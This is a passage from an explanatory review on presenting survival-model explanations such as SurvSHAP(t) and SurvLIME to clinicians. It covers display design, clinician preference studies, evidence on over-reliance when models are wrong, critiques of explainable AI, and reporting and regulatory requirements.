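SurvLIME generally ranks the variables differently from SurvSHAP(t), except for lymph nodes and tumour size. In its surrogate models, a larger tumour raises predicted survival for the first patient (39 mm tumour) and lowers it for the second (45 mm). The forest's predicted survival could in principle rise with tumour size near the first patient, but its average curve falls, so the result needs checking.

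For the first patient, a plot shows that the surrogate's survival curve is far from the forest's, so the explanation is unusable. The fit is better for the second patient but still poor. The estimated effects are also very close to zero, which makes their signs and order unreliable. Langbein and colleagues conclude that such problems limit SurvLIME's practical use.

SurvSHAP(t) gives the better explanation here because its contributions add up to the forest's predicted curve, but how much it attributes to each variable is uncertain for a woman of 80 with 30 nodes. Refitting the forest on bootstrap samples would show whether nodes, receptor level and age remain the main contributors to her prediction.

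An analyst could tell the first patient's doctor that the model predicts below-average recurrence-free survival, mainly because of the number of positive nodes, the progesterone receptor level and the patient's age, but should not claim that the patient would have stayed free of recurrence for longer with tamoxifen.

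## Presenting explanations to clinicians and checking that they help

Most of the plots and scores described so far suit an analyst who can spend days on a model. A clinician usually has a few minutes per patient and needs to know how high the patient's risk is, what drives it, how uncertain the estimate is, and when not to rely on the model.

### What a display should contain

A full survival curve shows more detail than most decisions need. In *Predicting graft and patient outcomes following kidney transplantation using interpretable machine learning*, Salaün, Knight and colleagues predict graft failure and death at 1, 5 and 10 years, which they consider generally sufficient for clinicians. The predictions should all come from one survival model, because separate models for each time can contradict one another, for instance by predicting a higher risk of graft failure within five years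 than within ten.

The drivers need a comparison group. A doctor can understand "her nine positive nodes lower her predicted five-year survival by 25 percentage points compared with the average patient" without further explanation, but "Nodes: −0.25" means little. The list of drivers should also be short. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 39 nurses and physicians, and 30 preferred to see only the few most important predictors.

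Even a perfect model leaves uncertainty about when a particular patient will have the event. With a constant hazard of 0.02 per month, half of all patients have it within 35 months, but a tenth have it within 5 months and another tenth still haven't had it after 115. *The PALLI-AI Framework*, a checklist for AI tools in palliative care, therefore favours ranges, or a best, worst and most likely case, over a single estimate. The model can also be wrong. Calibration data show how many patients with similar predictions survived, and refitting the model on bootstrap samples shows how much this patient's prediction depends on which patients were in the data. A display could read: "Predicted five-year survival 30%. Refitted models gave 22 to 41%. Of 100 past patients with similar predictions, 33 survived."

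A warning not to rely on the model is most useful when it appears for the patients it applies to. The software can check whether an important predictor is missing, whether the requested prediction time is later than most of the follow-up, and whether the training data contain anyone similar. The 80-year-old with 30 positive nodes in the German breast cancer data should have triggered such a warning. *The PALLI-AI Framework* also describes self-fulfilling predictions. If doctors withhold treatment because a model predicts an early death, the patient may die early and the model will look accurate.

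### The formats in use

| Format | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Survival curve | Showing the whole course of one patient or group | Doesn't show which predictors matter |
| Risk at fixed times | Decisions tied to a time, such as five years | Hides what happens in between |
| Nomogram | Calculating a prediction by hand | Needs a model whose effects add up |
| Effect curve | Showing how predictions change with one predictor | Looks like the effect of changing that predictor |
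| Attribution chart over time | Showing what drives one patient's prediction | Many overlapping lines |

Clinicians know survival curves best but can still misread them. Rwandarwacu (2025), in *Clinicians' Interpretation and Preferences for Survival Data Visualisation*, asked 32 doctors and medical students which of two groups had better survival. From a Kaplan–Meier plot, 56% answered correctly, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. After reading the correct interpretations, 81% answered correctly for a new plot. The study was a small online pilot without a control group, and most participants had trained in Rwanda, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. It still suggests that a few lines of explanation beside a plot are worth including.

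The same study tested plots of mean residual life, the average time remaining for people who are still event-free at time t. Accuracy rose from 44% to 81%, although most participants still preferred Kaplan–Meier. Mean residual life is what patients ask about, but it depends on the end of the survival curve. With the constant hazard of 0.02 per month, it is 50 months at the start. If follow-up ends at month 36, about 24 of those 50 months come from extrapolation. The restricted mean survival time avoids this extrapolation.

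A nomogram is a printed calculator that assigns points to each predictor's values and converts the total to a survival probability. In a Cox model with a coefficient of 0.405 per 10 mm of tumour size and 0.081 per positive node, one could assign 10 points per 10 mm and 2 points per node. A patient with a 30 mm tumour and 10 positive nodes gets 50 points, which adds 2.025 to her log-hazard. If five-year survival at zero points is 0.95, hers is 0.95^exp(2.025), or 0.68. The effect of extra points on survival depends on the total so far. The first 10 points lower survival by 2 percentage points, while 10 more would lower this patient's by 12. A forest does not assign fixed points to predictor values, so a nomogram drawn from one describes only a simplified surrogate.

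*Explainable Machine Learning Model for Predicting Postoperative Survival* includes a typical attribution chart. It plots SurvSHAP(t) contributions over time for a 56-year-old with stomach cancer, with values above zero for predictors that raise predicted survival. The accompanying text says that chemoradiotherapy "contributed to improved survival". It should say "improved *predicted* survival", because the chart cannot show how the treatment affected this patient.

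### Choosing how much detail to show

With eight predictors and 50 time points, an attribution chart contains 400 numbers for one patient. Baniecki and colleagues warn that the extra time dimension can overload readers, and call for research on how people perceive plots with many curves. Averaging over time reduces the 400 numbers to eight but can hide an effect completely. For example, a treatment that contributes +0.10 at one year, +0.02 at three years and −0.12 at five years has an average contribution of zero.

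A small table at fixed times is a reasonable compromise. For the 78-year-old woman with nine positive nodes, it might look like this:

| | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average predicted survival | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Nine positive nodes | −0.06 | −0.19 | −0.25 |
| Age 78 | −0.04 | −0.11 | −0.15 |
| Her predicted survival | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

If the model uses more predictors than the table lists, a row for "all others" keeps the columns adding up. The analyst should pick predictors by their largest contribution at any of the three times, so that a treatment with opposite early and late effects stays in the table. The full chart can stay hidden until the clinician clicks to open it. Haas, Högemann and Thomas recommend layering detail in this way in *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026), after interviewing 15 German heart clinicians.

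### What clinicians prefer

Very few studies have tested explanations designed for survival models on clinicians. The closest to such a test is *Visualizing and Interpreting Temporal Care Team Dynamics for Cancer Survival Risk Analysis* (2026), which links each cancer patient's changing risk to attributions and to data on the staff who treated them. Experts watched a demonstration and discussed whether the patterns made clinical sense, but some of them belonged to the team that built the system. Such a review can help improve the design but doesn't show whether doctors make better decisions with the system.

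Studies of other prediction models have compared formats more directly. Hou and Wang (2025) tested four formats in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, and Brown et al. and Haas et al. each tested three.

| Study | Participants | Predicted outcome | Formats | Favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and Wang | 32, mostly nurses | Death in hospital | Two kinds of word highlighting, similar patients, written reasons | Written reasons (15 people), LIME highlighting (12) |
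| Brown and colleagues | 39 nurses and physicians | Death or intensive care within 24 hours | Attributions, counterfactuals, if-then rules | Attributions |
| Haas and colleagues | 15 heart clinicians | Worsening heart failure | Attributions, counterfactuals, if-then rules | Attributions |

These preferences are weak evidence of quality. In Hou and Wang's study, the clinicians' favourite explanations came from GPT-4, a language model separate from the prediction model. GPT-4 received the patient's notes and the predicted outcome, and listed reasons for and against that outcome. Its answers were fluent, but nothing ensured that they matched how the prediction model had reached its result. Hou and Wang had also checked the examples for obvious errors before clinicians saw them.

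In the study by Brown and colleagues, participants agreed on average that each type of explanation increased their trust. On a scale from −2 to 2, attributions scored 0.54, counterfactuals 0.37 and rules 0.30. But all five cases were chosen to look high-risk to a clinician, and the model classified them as high-risk too. The study therefore can't show whether trust would drop, as it should, when the model is wrong.

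Doctors' opinions of an explanation may not match how they use it. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, an experiment on treating sepsis, doctors' ratings of the explanations' usefulness did not correlate with how closely they followed the AI's suggestions.

### Effects on accuracy and reliance

To measure what an explanation adds to a prediction, a study has to show the prediction with and without it. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) did this with nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician, who estimated fetal age from ultrasound images. Each participant judged 65 images without help, 65 with the model's estimate, and 65 with the estimate and an explanation that pointed to similar parts of training images.

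| | No AI | Prediction | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (days) | 23.5 | 15.7 | 14.3 |
| Agreement with the model | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |

Seeing the prediction clearly reduced the error. The further improvement with explanations could easily be chance (p = 0.6), and practice could also have contributed because explanations always came last. Confidence rose slightly but significantly, while trust in the model did not. Participants' responses varied widely. One participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98% once explanations appeared, and another's fell from 97% to 69%. Participants who called the explanations helpful tended to improve and others tended to get worse, but nothing known beforehand, such as experience, predicted who would benefit.

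Nicolson and colleagues also measured appropriate reliance, meaning following the model when it is more accurate than the person and ignoring it when it is less accurate. This rose from 65.8% to 69.2% with explanations, again not a significant change. The model alone had an average error of only 9.4 days, so most participants would have done better by copying it. With ten participants, the study could have been too small to detect a moderate benefit, but its results don't support the idea that explanations automatically build trust.

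Copying a model is dangerous when the model is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82% to 46% among the most experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among the least experienced. The experiment did not test explanations, which many people hope will prevent such mistakes.

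In a randomised trial published in JAMA, hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states judged whether a patient's acute respiratory failure came from pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. According to AHRQ PSNet, a US government site on patient safety, they were right 73% of the time without AI. A summary by Patient Safety Learning, *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), reports that accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points with a standard model and explanations. With a deliberately biased model it fell by 11.3 points, and explanations did not prevent this drop. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

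Other results are more favourable. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, found that explanations increased trust in 24 of 33 assessments and improved diagnostic performance in 23 of 34. However, some of these studies compared doctors without AI to doctors with both a prediction and an explanation, so the benefit may come from the prediction rather than the explanation. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, cites a better-designed study that varied whether the recommendations were correct, and found that clinicians with explanations were better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. But in an experiment cited by Haas and colleagues, heat maps made radiologists more accurate overall but less likely to overrule the model when it was wrong.

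The most relevant trial for survival predictions tested advice without explanations. Bruun, White and colleagues (2022), in *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death in advanced cancer*, asked 283 palliative care professionals to estimate the chance that patients would survive two weeks, then gave them advice and let them revise. Everyone received the same advice, but half were told that it came from an algorithm and half that it came from a colleague. The weight of advice is how far a person moves towards the advice, as a share of the gap between their first estimate and the advice. For example, someone who goes from 60% to 70% after advice of 80% gives it a weight of 0.5. The average weight was 0.44 for the "algorithm" and 0.31 for the "colleague", although participants in the algorithm group had read that the tool was only as accurate as a doctor or nurse.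 Because the label changed how much clinicians relied on a prognosis, a trial of survival explanations has to describe the model identically in every group.

Such a trial could follow a design proposed in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, which compares a prediction alone, a prediction with an explanation, and a prediction with an explanation and a statement of uncertainty. Some of the predictions should be wrong. Another group could receive false explanations, as in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, where the researchers shuffled the contributions among the predictors without telling the doctors. If doctors are just as confident with shuffled contributions as with the real ones, they are responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content.

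### Explanations that exposed a problem

Explanations have a better record when developers use them to examine a whole model. Baniecki and colleagues used them this way and found that their model of hospital stays relied on medical devices visible in the X-ray. The attribution for a single patient also showed this reliance, as the absence of devices lowered his predicted chance of a long stay. The model's C-index of 0.65 in cross-validation did not reveal the problem, because devices predict long stays equally well in test patients from the same hospital.

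Whether the model should rely on a visible breathing tube depends on how the hospital uses its predictions. The tube is useful information for planning next week's beds. But at a hospital that inserts tubes more readily, the same model would overestimate how long many patients stay. Baniecki and colleagues did not test the model elsewhere or show that a version without this predictor works better.

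They found another odd pattern in a forest for kidney cancer, where a normal white cell count lowered predicted survival. They ask whether the cause lies in the data or the model, but the plot can't show which. Comparing Kaplan–Meier curves for patients with normal and abnormal counts would help. If the curves show the same pattern, the forest has learned it from the data, and the next step is to look for an explanation, such as differences in stage or treatment.

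Salaün and colleagues compared a Cox model, a survival forest and a DeepHit network on 36,653 British kidney transplants, and preferred the network largely because its Shapley values looked clinically plausible. It gave the most weight to donor age and predicted higher risk for both old recipients and young ones, who often take their medication less reliably. The Cox model put heavy weight on the hospital and could only fit a straight line for age. The network had a C-index of 0.630 for graft failure, compared with 0.612 for the Cox model, and was no better at predicting death (0.790 and 0.792).

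This is a weak test because the researchers describe no advance rule for what would count as implausible, and people can come up with a medical explanation for many patterns. A large Cox coefficient for one hospital also isn't comparable with an average Shapley value, because the hospital may have treated few patients. A spline for recipient age in the Cox model would show the same bend, with an interval around it, although Salaün and colleagues object that splines would make the model harder to interpret.

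One of their charts also shows how easily a display can confuse readers. It breaks down the difference between the average ten-year prediction, 0.322, and one patient's prediction, 0.213. According to the caption, these numbers are predicted survival, but positive contributions raise the risk of graft failure. The patient is worse off than average if 0.213 is a probability of survival, but better off if it is a probability of failure.

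### Do explanations give false reassurance?

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam made the best-known case against explaining individual predictions. Like Rudin, they argue that a doctor cannot tell whether an explanation is wrong for the patient at hand. Doctors also have to interpret the explanation themselves. When they see a highlighted area on a chest X-ray, for example, they tend to assume that the model found what they would have looked for there, which makes the prediction seem better supported than it is. Ghassemi and colleagues therefore recommend "rigorous internal and external validation" as a more direct way to make models safe and trustworthy. They still consider explanations useful for developers looking for faults in a model.

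The argument also applies to survival models. An oncologist will find it plausible that nine positive nodes lowered a patient's predicted survival, whether her true chance of surviving five years is 30% or 60%.

Defenders reply that explanations let doctors catch implausible model behaviour. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models in heart surgery, agrees and adds that explanations help teams discuss individual cases in meetings, though it accepts that they are approximate and can be unstable. Validation also has limits, because a model that performs well on average can still make errors in a small group of patients.

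The JAMA trial is the most direct evidence on this dispute. It supports Ghassemi and colleagues, since clinicians were still misled even when the explanation highlighted the wrong thing. However, it tested image explanations, which clinicians have to interpret for themselves. An attribution for a survival model names its predictors, and a doctor may find it easier to object to "hospital: −0.15" than to a coloured patch on an X-ray. Nobody seems to have tested this. For now, the evidence justifies using explanations to audit survival models before deployment, but not relying on them as a safeguard against wrong predictions for individual patients.

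### Reporting guidelines and regulation

TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a 27-item checklist for reporting studies of clinical prediction models. Researchers who follow it describe how they built the model, give enough detail for others to use it, and explain how users should handle missing or poor-quality inputs. They also report performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups. The checklist has no separate item for explanations of individual predictions, so a study can follow it fully without including any attribution charts.

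The EU's AI Act places stricter duties on high-risk systems, and Haas and colleagues note that clinical systems are often in this category. Article 13 requires such systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output, with instructions that state their accuracy and limitations. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system can disregard or override its output and are aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. The Act does not prescribe an explanation method such as Shapley values. EU lawmakers have been revising when the duties for high-risk systems apply, so developers need to check the current dates.

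In the United States, federal law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis of its recommendations. In *On the importance of interpretable machine learning predictions*, Lu, Swisher and colleagues (2023) note that the Food and Drug Administration's guidance also stresses independent review. Medical Xpress (2023) reports that the agency calls for model logic transparent or explainable enough for clinicians to review. An attribution chart can help with this review, but a clinician also needs to know which patients' data the developers used and how well the model performed in validation.

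### A checklist for judging a published explanation

1. **Question.** Does it describe the model, the population or the effect of an intervention, and does the wording match? "Contributed to survival" is a warning sign.
2. **Accuracy.** Did the model predict well in new patients, including its probabilities, and did it beat a Cox model with curves and interactions?
3. **Labels.** Can you tell which output the plot shows, at what time, and compared with whom?
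4. **Data.** How many patients were still at risk at the times shown, and how many had predictor values in the range shown?
5. **Correlation.** Did the method create impossible patients, and does a method that stays closer to the data give a similar answer?
6. **Fidelity.** Do the contributions add up to the prediction, or does the surrogate's curve match the model's?
7. **Stability.** Does the result survive new random seeds and, more importantly, refitting the model? Do any intervals include that variation?
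8. **Benchmark.** Is there something to compare the result with? Salaün and colleagues added a column of random noise to their data and kept only the predictors that ranked above it.
9. **Users.** Did clinicians make decisions with and without the explanation, including cases where the model was wrong? Haas and colleagues cite a review of 213 heart studies in which almost half did not evaluate their explanations at all, and only 11% relied on feedback from health professionals.
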